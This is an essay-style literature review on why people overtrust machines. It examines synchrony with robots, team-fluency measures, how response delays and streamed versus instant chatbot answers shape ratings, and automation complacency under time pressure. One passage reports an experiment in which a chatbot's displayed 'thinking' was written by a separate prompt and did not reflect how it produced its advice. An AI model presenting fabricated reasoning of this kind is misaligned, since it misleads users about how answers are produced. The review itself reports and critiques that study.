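People who have just marched in step with strangers for seven minutes can probably guess what the researchers hope to find. *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research* (Atwood, Schachner and Mehr, 2022) argues that such guesses, together with cues from experimenters who know the hypothesis, may produce much of the reported effect of synchrony on prosocial behavior.

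To test this, they described Wiltermuth and Heath's walk to 216 people, who did not do the walk themselves, and asked how the walkers would feel afterwards. The respondents predicted that people who walked in step would feel more connected, more trusting and more like a team. They also predicted that the walkers would feel more similar to each other, though this result did not survive a correction for the number of comparisons. They did not predict that the walkers would be happier. Wiltermuth and Heath had found the same pattern, including the lack of an effect on happiness, and the predicted effects did not differ detectably in size from the real ones.

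Atwood and colleagues also point to failed replications. Schachner and a colleague twice repeated the synchrony procedure from Wiltermuth and Heath's third experiment, using experimenters who did not know which group was which, and found that synchrony did not increase cooperation, conformity or trust.

Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023), in *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect*, reply that synchrony has effects even where expectations are unlikely to cause them. Fourteen-month-old infants were more helpful after being bounced in time with an adult, even though different experimenters ran the bouncing and the helping test. Infants also preferred puppets that had moved in time with them. In a double-blind virtual-reality experiment, adults felt closer to avatars that moved in time with them.

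Tunçgenç and colleagues also doubt that the prediction study shows much, because "people expect things that happen to happen". This is a good point, since people can predict that a hot drink will warm them, and nobody concludes that the warmth is a placebo. Atwood and colleagues had already considered that the expectation might be accurate. They thought this unlikely, and argued that even an accurate expectation would inflate the reported effects.

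The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Atwood and colleagues allow that there may be a real effect, smaller than the one reported, and Tunçgenç and colleagues agree that experiments need to allow for expectations. But the evidence in the reply has little bearing on overtrust, because the virtual-reality result is about closeness and most infants are too young to take advice. In *GrooVR*, a study in which people drummed with avatars, those who drummed in synchrony also reported more affiliation with the avatar but behaved no differently in an economic game that tested altruism and trust. *Virtual social interactions during the COVID-19 pandemic* mentions other studies with virtual agents that found no social effects of synchrony.

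### Moving in time with a robot

In many studies of robots, people only watch the robot. They may still conclude that it is attentive or capable, but the kind of blurring Rennung and Göritz describe depends on a person's own movements matching a partner's, so watching alone shouldn't produce it.

For *In Good Company?* (2015), Lehmann, Saez-Pons and colleagues showed 119 people three one-minute videos online. In each, an actor arranged plastic flowers in a vase while Care-O-bot 3, a service robot without a face or an obvious head, stood across the table. The robot turned and leaned to follow the actor's hands in one video, always turned the opposite way in another, and stayed still in the last. The viewers then rated the robot on scales from 1 to 5.

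| | Likeability | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Robot follows the actor's hands | 3.47 | 3.13 |
| Robot turns the opposite way | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Robot stays still | 2.20 | 2.00 |

These differences are large, and perceived intelligence is closer to reliability than are the liking and closeness that most synchrony experiments measure. The measure covered whether the robot seemed competent, knowledgeable and responsible, among other things. The robot had only turned toward some flowers, which gave viewers no evidence of knowledge. However, its perceived intelligence score was 3.13, just above the neutral point of 3.

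It's less clear that timing caused the difference. The robot that turned the opposite way responded to the actor as much as the one that followed, and at the same moments. *Affiliative Effects of Interpersonal Synchrony* describes two largely untested explanations for why synchrony makes people like each other: the partners act at the same time, or each one's actions predict the other's. Both moving robots arguably met both conditions, but one seemed to be looking at the flowers and the other seemed to be ignoring them. A robot that followed the actor's hands two seconds late would have tested timing better, but Lehmann and colleagues did not include one. Each viewer also saw all three videos, which made the difference between them obvious, so the expectations that worry Atwood and colleagues could easily have influenced the results.

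When people moved with a robot themselves, the results were mostly null. In *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019) had 54 people each turn their head from side to side while facing a robot. In one session the person and robot mirrored each other's movements, and in another they avoided mirroring. The robot led half of the participants, and the other half led the robot. When participants led in the mirrored session, a motion tracker on their cap let the robot copy them with minimal delay.

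Heijnen and colleagues tested whether synchrony made the robot seem more human. Participants answered questions such as whether the robot could have intentions, decided how to split a sum of money with it, and did a *joint Simon task* with it. In this task, colored squares appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the person responded to one color while the robot responded to the other. People tend to answer faster when a square appears on the side they have to turn toward, even though its position is irrelevant. When two partners share the task, researchers take a larger difference in speed as a sign that each has the other's part in mind.

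Synchrony changed none of these. However, people in the group that followed the robot's lead responded more slowly overall after moving out of time with it. Heijnen and colleagues conclude that either their design was poor or synchrony doesn't make a robot seem more human. They had planned for an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller one. Opposite effects might also have canceled out, since a robot that refuses to copy someone can seem to have a mind of its own. Even a clear result would have been about how human the robot seemed, not how reliable people thought it was.

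In the most recent of these experiments, participants again watched instead of taking part. Correia and Marques-Quinteiro (2025), in *Synchronous motion predicts enhanced perceived human–robot teamwork*, showed 34 people online two videos of a person and a humanoid robot moving their heads, once in synchrony and once not. Viewers rated the pair in the synchronized video as more fluent, more cohesive and better able to do well on a collaborative task. Their wish to join the pair did not differ significantly between the two videos.

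Viewers who saw the synchronized video first rated the other video 2.42 points lower for fluency, while those who saw the synchronized video second rated it only 1.17 points higher than the first. Correia and Marques-Quinteiro take this to mean that people judge a robot harshly when it loses a rhythm it had kept. This could matter for overtrust, since a robot that occasionally lost its timing might lose some of the trust it had gained from good timing. But viewers could also have produced this pattern by using the first video as a standard for judging the second.

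Of the findings in these robot studies, the viewers' belief that the pair would work well together comes closest to unearned confidence, because they had seen only head movements and not any work. It would be a sensible guess about two people, since people who cooperate and get on well tend to fall into time with each other, as the title of *Work together, move together* puts it. But a robot can keep time because someone programmed it to. The viewers were also judging the pair, so it isn't clear how much of the credit went to the robot. None of them had to rely on the robot, and it never made a mistake that they could have gone along with.

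### Measuring how smoothly a team works

In a factory or a kitchen, good timing usually means doing different things at the right moments. Robotics researchers call this *team fluency*, and the standard measures come from the roboticist Guy Hoffman. *Human idle time* and *robot idle time* are the shares of the task that each partner spends doing nothing. *Concurrent activity* is the share during which both are working. *Functional delay* is the total of the gaps between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's next action, as a share of the task. If a partner starts before the other has finished, the overlap counts as a negative gap.

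In a hypothetical example, a robot brings a tray, a person packs it, the robot moves it to the next bench, and the person labels it. One version of the robot doesn't move until the person has finished packing, while the other starts reaching for the tray two seconds before then.

| | Robot that waits | Robot that anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| Robot brings the tray | 0–5 s | 0–5 s |
| Person packs it | 6–12 s | 6–12 s |
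| Robot moves it | 14–19 s | 10–15 s |
| Person labels it | 20–24 s | 16–20 s |
| Human idle time | 14 of 24 s (58%) | 10 of 20 s (50%) |
| Robot idle time | 14 of 24 s (58%) | 10 of 20 s (50%) |
| Concurrent activity | 0 of 24 s (0%) | 2 of 20 s (10%) |
| Functional delay | 4 of 24 s (17%) | 0 of 20 s (0%) |

The robot that waits leaves gaps of one, two and one seconds, which add up to four. The robot that anticipates leaves gaps of one, minus two and one seconds, which add up to zero, although there are still two moments when nobody is doing anything. The anticipating robot is better on every measure and saves four seconds. But a robot that brought the wrong tray on the same schedule would get the same scores, because none of these measures depends on whether the work is right.

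Researchers also ask people how fluent a team seemed, but their questions can measure trust as well as fluency. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, used eight statements from Hoffman's work. These include that the team worked fluently together and that the robot was trustworthy. Others concern the robot's intelligence and its commitment to the team's success.

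If a researcher averages such statements into a fluency score and then reports that fluency correlates with trust, part of that correlation is automatic. Even if people's answers to the eight statements were unrelated and varied equally, the average would correlate with the answer about trust at 1/√8, or about 0.35, because that answer is one-eighth of the average. A separate trust questionnaire would reduce the problem but not remove it, since the fluency score would still include a question about much the same thing.

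Weiss and colleagues avoided this by analyzing each statement separately. They filmed a person and an industrial robot called Sawyer working at a shared table, and made five sets of three videos that differed in timing. In one set, functional delay ranged from 7.7 percent of the task down to −5 percent. About 50 people recruited online watched each set and rated how much they agreed with the eight statements.

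For most statements in every set, the results favored no difference between the videos. The clearest exception was in the set that varied how much of the time both partners were active or both were idle. Viewers rated the team as more fluent when the partners spent more time working simultaneously, and the data were about 18 times as likely if the videos differed in rated fluency as if they didn't. Viewers also found the robot somewhat more cooperative when there was less functional delay, but the evidence for this was very weak.

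The exceptions never included the statement that the robot was trustworthy. In all five sets, the results favored timing having no effect on agreement with that statement, though in at least one the evidence was too weak to settle much. This counts against the idea that smooth timing by itself makes a robot seem trustworthy, but Weiss and colleagues varied the timing only modestly, and their viewers were again watching someone else work with the robot. A person who has to wait for the next tray, or who finds it already there, might notice the timing much more.

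## The view that a wait is taken as a sign of thought

According to the second of the four views, people who ask a machine a question take a wait as a sign that it is working on the problem, so they give a slow answer too much credit and an instant one too little. If so, waiting for an answer differs from waiting for a robot to bring the next tray, which people will probably hold against the robot.

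Users have some reason to take a wait as a sign of thought. Companies now offer "fast" and "thinking" versions of their chatbots, and the thinking versions spend longer computing, often with better results. But a chatbot may also be slow because many people are using it at once or because its answer is long, and users can't easily tell these causes apart.

### The effort heuristic

The *effort heuristic* is the tendency to judge work as better when it seems to have taken more time or effort. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, describe how Kruger and colleagues tested it in 2004. People judged two paintings by the same artist. Some heard that the first took 18 hours and the second 4, and the others heard the opposite. Whichever painting had supposedly taken 18 hours got the higher rating.

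Later attempts to repeat the 2004 experiments had mixed results. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, a 2023 project found the effect with paintings but not with a poem. The project's second attempt with the poem had a mixed result.

The heuristic also seems to depend on what people believe about the work. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, led some participants to think good art takes effort and others to think it takes talent. Only the first group judged art to be better when more effort had gone into it. The same could easily be true of machines, since someone who thinks good computers are fast has no reason to be impressed by a slow one.

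### The labor illusion

Buell and Norton applied the idea to websites in *The Labor Illusion* (2011). In what they call the labor illusion, people value a service more because it appears to be working hard for them, even if the results are no better.

In the first experiment, 266 people searched for flights on an imitation travel site. For some, the results appeared instantly. The others waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a plain progress bar or one with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices. People who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

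In a second experiment, 118 people each used two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose. When the slow site showed the work it was doing, 62 percent preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63 percent after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42 percent preferred it at 30 seconds and 23 percent at 60.

People liked the display of the work but didn't like the wait. In the first experiment, they tended to value the service less as the wait got longer, whether or not they could see the work. An instant result, however, leaves no time for a display.

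This may also have little to do with trust. The value score combined how good the service seemed, whether people wanted to use it, what they would pay and whether others would approve. Buell and Norton argue that the display works partly through reciprocity, in which people feel that the site has made an effort for them and want to return the favor. Someone can be grateful to a travel site for searching hard without believing that it has found the cheapest flight.

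### Waiting for a chatbot's first word

Tan and colleagues gave each of 240 participants a chatbot that always waited either 2, 9 or 20 seconds before replying. During the wait, participants saw little except a pulsing cursor, with no label to suggest that the chatbot was thinking. All were American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as helping someone choose between a promotion and a new job. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the replies.

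After three tasks, participants rated the replies on seven qualities, including thoughtfulness.

| Wait before the first word | Noticed a delay | Thoughtfulness, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 27% | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 66% | 6.09 |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 6.11 |

People rated replies as less thoughtful after a 2-second wait than after a 9- or 20-second wait, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also rated replies as less useful after 2 seconds than after 9 (6.19 against 6.44). Neither rating was higher after 20 seconds than after 9.

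The two ratings closest to overtrust were whether the replies showed a correct grasp of the task and whether participants trusted the information. Neither changed detectably. The first result also counts somewhat against the view that people take promptness as understanding, because 2-second replies were rated no higher for understanding than 20-second ones. But ratings were high in every condition, with trust averaging between 5.8 and 6.2, so they had little room to rise.

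The evidence for the other two effects isn't very strong either. With a strict correction for testing seven ratings, the result for thoughtfulness would be borderline and the one for usefulness would no longer be significant. Participants sent about the same number of prompts and copied the chatbot's text about as often at every wait. Tan and colleagues didn't plant errors in the replies, so they can't say whether a wait makes people more likely to miss one.

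The 140 participants who noticed a delay also explained how they interpreted it. About 45 percent said it made little or no difference, and 31 percent took it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14 percent suspected a technical problem, including one who waited 20 seconds at a time and wondered whether their internet connection had dropped. So even among people who notice a wait, taking it as a sign of thought is common but far from universal.

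### The same answer, streamed or all at once

Much larger effects appeared on compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous chatbots side by side, and can vote for one or call it a tie. The site's designers expected speed to help, if anything, and wrote that faster answers "may be perceived as more fluent or reliable".

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, noticed that the site had accidentally run an experiment on this. In March 2026 it began to store answers to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the software at random either requested a new answer, which streamed onto the screen, or replayed a stored one. The programmers had meant the replays to look like streaming, with brief pauses between pieces of text, but a bug shortened the pauses. The typical replay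 finished in 0.3 seconds, while the typical new answer to the same set of prompts took 4.3 seconds.

The random draw makes this a fair comparison. Replayed and new answers came from the same models in response to the same prompts, and their lengths differed by only about 1 percent. Replays won 22 percent of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a replay and a new answer. After adjusting for the prompt, the pair of models and the week, Chen and colleagues estimate that replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4).

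That figure covers only votes with a winner. The effect was large among people who stated a preference, but most visitors didn't vote, and many of those who did called a tie. Across all conversations in which a replay was possible, replaying an answer lowered its win rate by 1.5 points, from 11.2 percent, and raised its loss rate by 2.3 points, from 11.0 percent.

Chen and colleagues could also compare identical texts, because each stored answer had first streamed to someone else. The 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms won 57 percent of those votes when they streamed and 29 percent when they appeared at once. The software didn't assign the two forms of each text at random, but the comparison rules out the possibility that the replayed answers were worse.

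Visitors could attach labels to their votes, and they mostly used them to criticize the content of the replays. When the same text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The last difference is especially relevant here because the speed at which a text appears doesn't affect whether it is correct. But the labels were optional and visitors chose them along with the vote, so some may have disliked the answer first and then looked for a reason. Chen and colleagues make the same point and don't treat the labels as a measure of what voters believed about any particular claim.

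Replays got fewer thumbs-ups even when no new answer was being written next to them, though that contrast made the drop larger. Visitors could also give individual answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and when neither answer was a replay, an answer got a thumbs-up 5.6 percent of the time. The rate was 1.4 percentage points lower for a replay next to another replay, and 3.0 points lower for a replay next to a new answer.

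None of this shows whether people overrate streamed answers or underrate instant ones. If a replayed answer was right, people who called it incorrect trusted it too little. But nearly all chatbots stream their answers, so users normally see the version that gets more credit, even when the answer is wrong.

### Why a longer wait earned no credit

If people credited streamed answers for the time they took, those that took longer should have done even better. Chen and colleagues tested this with 324,029 conversations in which both answers streamed.

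Slow answers tend to be long, and long answers tend to win, so they couldn't just compare fast answers with slow ones. They worked out how long each model usually took to write an answer of a given length and counted the remaining time as slowness. Some of that slowness might still depend on the question, so they also ran the comparison using only the slowness caused by congestion, which they estimated from how slow the same model was for other visitors that day. Visitors on a busy day waited longer for reasons unrelated to their questions.

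Slower answers didn't win more often. Using delays caused by congestion, Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling an answer's response time lowered its chance of winning by about 2 points, with a plausible range from a 5.4-point drop to a 1.4-point gain. A small benefit is possible, but it would be far smaller than the 25.8-point gap between streamed and instant answers.

Long waits did make people less likely to continue the conversation. When the first answers took twice as long, visitors were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23 percent, and most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of waits. Across 4.4 million ChatGPT replies in WildChat, a public collection, users were also less likely to send another message after a slow reply. Votes don't measure this effect when both answers are slow, because one of them still has to win.

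The apparent conflict with Tan and colleagues' results may arise because their study delayed only the first word, while congestion lengthened the whole time up to the last word. compar:IA also holds back both answers until both models have begun, so a voter can hardly tell which one took longer to start. A silent pause before the first word might still make people judge an answer more favorably, but these votes wouldn't show it. The estimate also covers only the net effect, so some visitors may have rewarded slow answers while others punished them.

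### Effort or readability

Chen and colleagues give two possible explanations for the penalty on instant answers. The first is that text that unfolds looks like work in progress, as the list of airlines did on the travel site, while text that appears all at once looks as if no work went into it. The second is readability. People can read along as text streams, but they are more likely to skim a page that appears suddenly, and someone who has skimmed an answer might well call it incomplete.

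Chen and colleagues cite some earlier findings that fit the second explanation. Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed people the same AI-written texts at different speeds and found that speed had a small effect on how people rated their quality. Ratings were highest when the text appeared slightly faster than reading pace. Jin and Gong (2026) found that people accept AI answers more readily when they appear word by word than when they appear line by line, because they feel more immersed. This difference was smaller when people needed to understand the content.

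Both explanations predict that extra time has no effect once the text appears gradually. Visitors see the same text being written whether it takes 20 seconds or 40, and slowing it below reading speed doesn't make it easier to follow. The null result for longer waits therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues suggest showing people the same answer over the same period, either steadily or mostly in a final burst. They would tell half the readers that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. Knowing this should weaken readers' preference for the steady version if they give credit for effort, but not if they just find it easier to read.

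Only the effort explanation supports the view in this section, because it involves an inference about the machine. Readability would produce the same votes even if nobody thought about the chatbot. A third possibility is that people are used to streaming, so an answer without it looks canned. The replays were canned, so voters who suspected this were right, but that did not make the text worse.

### Slow algorithms and slow people

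Efendić and colleagues found that people judge a machine less favorably when it responds slowly, at least when its job is to make predictions. They ran seven studies with a total of 1,928 people. In most of them, participants imagined working in a job such as sales officer and got forecasts from either a human colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast. Each forecast came with a note that it had arrived "immediately" or "after a long pause", or something similar, but participants did not actually wait. They then rated how accurate they thought the forecast was.

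These are the averages from the third study, with 486 people, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Quick forecast | Slow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Responding slowly helped the human forecaster a great deal and hurt the algorithm slightly. Participants thought slow forecasts took more effort in both cases, but they gave only the human credit for it. A likely reason is that 81 percent thought forecasting sales was difficult for a person, while 79 percent thought it was easy for an algorithm. People seem to expect a colleague to take care and a computer to calculate quickly.

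In two further studies with 100 people each, Efendić and colleagues varied how difficult the prediction was. They told participants that the human or the algorithm had nine or ten useful pieces of information, which made the prediction easy, or only one or two, which made it very difficult. When the prediction was difficult, participants rated slow forecasts as more accurate than quick ones. When it was easy, they rated slow forecasts as less accurate in one study and about as accurate in the other.

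The results don't fully support Efendić and colleagues' conclusion that difficulty matters more than whether the forecaster is a person or a machine. Those comparisons combine humans and algorithms, and slowness still helped the humans more than the algorithms in both studies. For algorithms alone, speed made no significant difference, and only about 50 people judged the algorithm in each study. There is therefore little direct evidence that people judge an algorithm more favorably for being slow on a hard problem, though they no longer clearly judge it less favorably.

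The last study comes closest in this section to measuring reliance. It used real predictions for English football matches, made by an algorithm from the website FiveThirtyEight. Two hundred people saw 12 predictions, each with a response time of either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13. They chose three predictions to bet on and earned five pence for each one that came true. Of the 600 choices, 381 (63.5 percent) were quick predictions. The preference was stronger among Americans (67.6 percent) than among British participants (59.3 percent), who knew the league better. People probably rely more on response time when they have little other information.

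The experimenters had assigned the response times at random, so quick predictions were as likely to come true as slow ones, and betting on the quick ones didn't make participants do worse on average. This shows that timing can determine which of several outputs people rely on, but not that it makes them rely on a bad one they would otherwise have rejected.

Two other results are relevant to systems that people use every day. In another study of football predictions, 236 people each saw either only quick predictions or only slow ones. The slow predictions scored 0.44 points lower on the first match and 0.78 points lower on the twelfth, so the penalty grew with experience. In a study on whether people would ignore the algorithm and ask a colleague, those who knew nothing about its speed gave about the same answers as people did for quick predictions. This suggests that people assumed the algorithm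 would be quick and marked it down when it wasn't.

### Watching a chatbot "think"

Many chatbots now fill the wait with text about what they are doing, much like Buell and Norton's travel site. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people describe two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about a difficult feeling. Two groups saw a panel with the chatbot's supposed thinking for five seconds before the advice appeared. The panel showed expressions of empathy to one group and promises of expert guidance and reliable knowledge to the other. A third group saw no panel.

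GPT-4o generated the advice from the same instructions in all three groups. The text in the panel came from a separate prompt, which instructed the model to state the chatbot's values and not to describe the actual reply. The "thinking" was therefore not a record of how the chatbot arrived at its advice.

People who saw the expert panel rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 for those who saw no panel. The score combines three statements about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions with one about trust, so it isn't clear how much of the difference was in trust. People who saw the expert panel also rated the chatbot's competence slightly higher, but not significantly.

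Participants' comments suggest that some did take the display as a sign of effort. One said the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". But the display also raised expectations that the advice couldn't always meet. Another participant, who had expected a strategic, personal answer and got a basic one, complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Such disappointment limits how much undeserved trust these displays can create, but only if users can tell that the answer is poor, which people asking for medical advice often can't.

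This experiment can't isolate the effect of timing. Cox and colleagues didn't include a group that waited five seconds with a blank panel, which would have helped. People who saw the expert panel also read that the advice would rest on good evidence, and they may simply have believed it.

### Can both views be right?

Most of the evidence for this view and for the view that people take promptness as understanding comes from different time scales, so both can be true even though they seem to contradict each other. Templeton and colleagues changed the gaps in spoken conversation by a fraction of a second, while Tan and colleagues compared waits of 2 seconds or more in text. People could want a spoken answer to begin soon and still think less of a written answer that appeared instantly.

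People may also take a prompt start as a sign that someone was listening, and time spent after that as a sign that they are thinking about the answer. A person who says "Good question, let me check" at once, then takes ten seconds, seems both attentive and thoughtful.

Time scale can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence conflicts even among waits of several seconds. Efendić and colleagues' participants preferred predictions that took 1 to 3 seconds over ones that took 11 to 13, while Tan and colleagues' participants found replies more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2. A better explanation is that people compare a wait with the time they think the task should take. According to Efendić and colleagues, Kupor and colleagues found something similar for human decisions in 2014. People thought better of a decision that had taken more thought if it was hard, but not if it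 was easy.

In a hypothetical example, a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a chatbot has handled a question properly, and then waits ten seconds for the answer. If the question is hard, the user might expect a ten-second wait 60 percent of the time from a chatbot that is handling it properly and 20 percent of the time from one that isn't, so the wait raises the user's estimate to 75 percent. If the question is easy, the user might expect that wait only 5 percent of the time from a chatbot that is handling it properly and 20 percent of the time from one that isn't, so the wait lowers the estimate to 20 percent.

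Expectations also depend on who seems to be answering. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas (2026) in which AI helped human agents answer customer-service chats. Customers who had just seen a chatbot fail to understand them took unusually fast replies from these agents as a sign that they were still talking to a chatbot, and their mood got worse.

The votes on compar:IA don't fully fit this explanation. Many of the repeated prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, which nobody should expect a computer to need time to answer. Yet replays lost about 19 points even when the answers were short. That estimate is imprecise and could be close to zero, but if it's right, people must also compare a chatbot with how chatbots usually behave, whatever the task. Tan and colleagues' results also give the explanation little support, because the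 wait had about the same effect for creative tasks and advice.

This view may also be hard to disprove, because someone can always say that people expected a quick answer if slowness hurts, or a slow one if it helps. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask people how long a task should take before showing them how long it took. Most of the evidence here consists of votes and ratings, so researchers would also need to measure whether people believe the answer, as some other experiments from 2026 do.

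Voice assistants would be a good way to test this view, because a pause of two or three seconds is very long in conversation but short for working something out. An experimenter could put the same pause before the answers to an easy question and a hard one. The pause should lower trust in both answers if people apply their conversational habits to machines, but only in the easy answer if they judge the pause by the difficulty of the question.

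## The view that speed leaves people less time and less reason to check

According to the third of the four views, good timing causes overreliance because it makes people less likely to check a system's output. When a system responds quickly and smoothly, people have less time to check and less reason to. They can then accept a wrong answer without believing that the machine understood them or thought hard about the question. On this view, a pause before a voice assistant's answer would matter mainly because it gives the listener time to think.

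The view comes from research on automation in cockpits and control rooms, where operators rarely treat the machine as someone to talk to.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little, so that its failures go unnoticed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced it in the laboratory with 40 people and a simple flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

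After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some of those in the constant group had automation that was consistently poor, so a good record can't be the whole explanation. The constancy itself seems to have made them less attentive. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and constant reliability made no difference.

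Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute such results to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, because people with several things to do give the least attention to whatever seems to need it least. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. There is some sense in it, since a pilot who watched every gauge equally would fly badly.

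The review treats *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice without examining it enough, as a closely related problem. This bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a programmer overlooks a bug that a coding assistant didn't mention. In a commission error, the person does something wrong because the system recommended it.

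Parasuraman and colleagues varied reliability, not speed, so their result doesn't directly apply to timing. Replies that always arrive in the same easy rhythm could plausibly have a similar effect to constant reliability, because nothing about them draws the user's attention back, but these experiments didn't test that. Their single-task result also suggests that someone who asks a chatbot one question and reads the answer should be fairly safe, while someone who talks to a voice assistant while cooking, or supervises several coding agents at once, is much closer to the situation in which complacency appeared.

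### When a check is worth the time

People also decide, more or less deliberately, whether a particular answer is worth checking. A simple rule says that they should check when

p × L > C

where p is the chance they see of the answer being wrong, L is the loss if they accept a wrong answer, and C is the cost of checking.

In a hypothetical example, a programmer uses an AI assistant whose code is wrong 10 percent of the time. A check takes 3 minutes, and a missed error takes 40 minutes to repair later. The expected loss from not checking is 0.10 × 40, or 4 minutes, so checking saves time on average. If the assistant's quick, smooth replies make the error rate feel like 5 percent, the expected loss seems to be only 2 minutes, and the programmer stops checking. The break-even error rate is 3/40, or 7.5 percent, so a fairly small misjudgment is enough to change the decision.

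Checking all 100 answers would take 300 minutes. Accepting them all unchecked would let through ten errors, which would take 400 minutes to repair. The programmer loses 100 minutes by not checking, but may well feel faster at first because the repairs don't come until later.

Other changes can tip the balance too.

| Situation | Expected loss from not checking | Cost of checking | Does checking seem to pay? |
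|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer knows the error rate is 10% | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | Yes |
| Smooth replies make it feel like 5% | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | No |
| A deadline makes each minute now worth 1.5 later ones | 4 minutes | 4.5 minutes | No |
| A check would catch only 70% of errors | 2.8 minutes | 3 minutes | No |

The deadline has this effect only if the repairs come after it. If the repairs must also be done before the deadline, the value of the 40 minutes rises in the same proportion, and checking is still worthwhile.

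Of the three programmers who stop checking, only the one who thinks the error rate is 5 percent overtrusts the assistant. The programmer with a deadline knows exactly how often it is wrong and lets the errors through anyway. Both accept all ten wrong answers, so they would look the same in an experiment that counts only the acceptance of wrong advice. To distinguish them, researchers would also have to ask people how often they think the system is wrong. A reminder of the true error rate could help the first programmer, but the second already knows it.

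A fast reply might also make a check feel longer than it is. After a two-second reply, a three-minute check makes the whole job about 90 times as long. After a ten-minute reply, it makes the job 30 percent longer. The rule treats the two cases alike because the check takes three minutes either way, but people may be less willing to check after the fast reply.

The rule implies that people should check more when more is at stake, because L is larger, but there is some evidence that they don't follow it very closely. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often, although this was a trend and not a firm result. Longer deliberation generally went with rejecting more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, but higher stakes seemed to shift that pattern toward relying on the AI even when it was wrong. Perhaps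 people who are worried about a mistake spend the extra time persuading themselves that the AI's answer must be right. Since a slow decision isn't necessarily a careful one, researchers shouldn't use decision time as a stand-in for checking.

### Deadlines and AI advice

Several recent experiments have tested whether people rely on AI more when they are in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images. Such estimates matter because a genetic test can give a false negative on a sample with too few tumor cells. The experts judged 20 images on their own and then, at least two weeks later, again with predictions from a working AI model. Each time, half of the images had a time limit. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

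To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues compared how far each expert had moved from the first estimate with how far the final one still was from the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

An expert who first estimated 20 percent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 percent and settled on 30 percent would score 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the expert kept the first estimate, and 1 means the expert adopted the AI's. By this measure, the experts relied on the AI significantly more when their time was limited.

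This score counts any change from the first estimate, even one away from the AI's, so it could rise without any extra reliance if people's estimates become more erratic when they hurry. However, in a separate regression analysis, the AI's prediction also carried more weight under time pressure, though still slightly less than the experts' own first estimates.

Experts showed automation bias in about 7 percent of the 560 assisted estimates, moving from the correct side of an important threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. Time limits didn't make this more frequent, but when it happened under a time limit, the final estimates were further from the truth. With only about 40 such cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in frequency.

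Relying more on the AI when rushed was also partly sensible. Time limits made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, and the AI reduced that loss. A doctor with only ten seconds to decide may do better by trusting a decent system than by guessing.

Researchers disagree about how well established the effect of time pressure is. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new measure of reliance, cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on tools, and considers the link secure enough to test the measure against. Forty people built small web applications with AI tools of their choice, half with a one-hour limit and half with a four-hour limit. If the measure was valid, the one-hour group was expected to score higher. This is a reasonable way to test a measure, but because it assumes that time pressure increases reliance, the result can't also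 be independent evidence for that effect.

Rosbach and colleagues describe the earlier findings as mixed. They cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. One possible reason for such differences is that consulting a system also takes time, so people in a hurry may skip its advice rather than accept it unchecked.

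A larger problem with using these experiments to support the view is that the time pressure came from a deadline the experimenters set, not from a fast AI. A faster AI should leave people *more* time to check. If someone has an hour and asks 20 questions, cutting each wait from 30 seconds to 2 frees more than nine minutes, enough for three of the programmer's checks.

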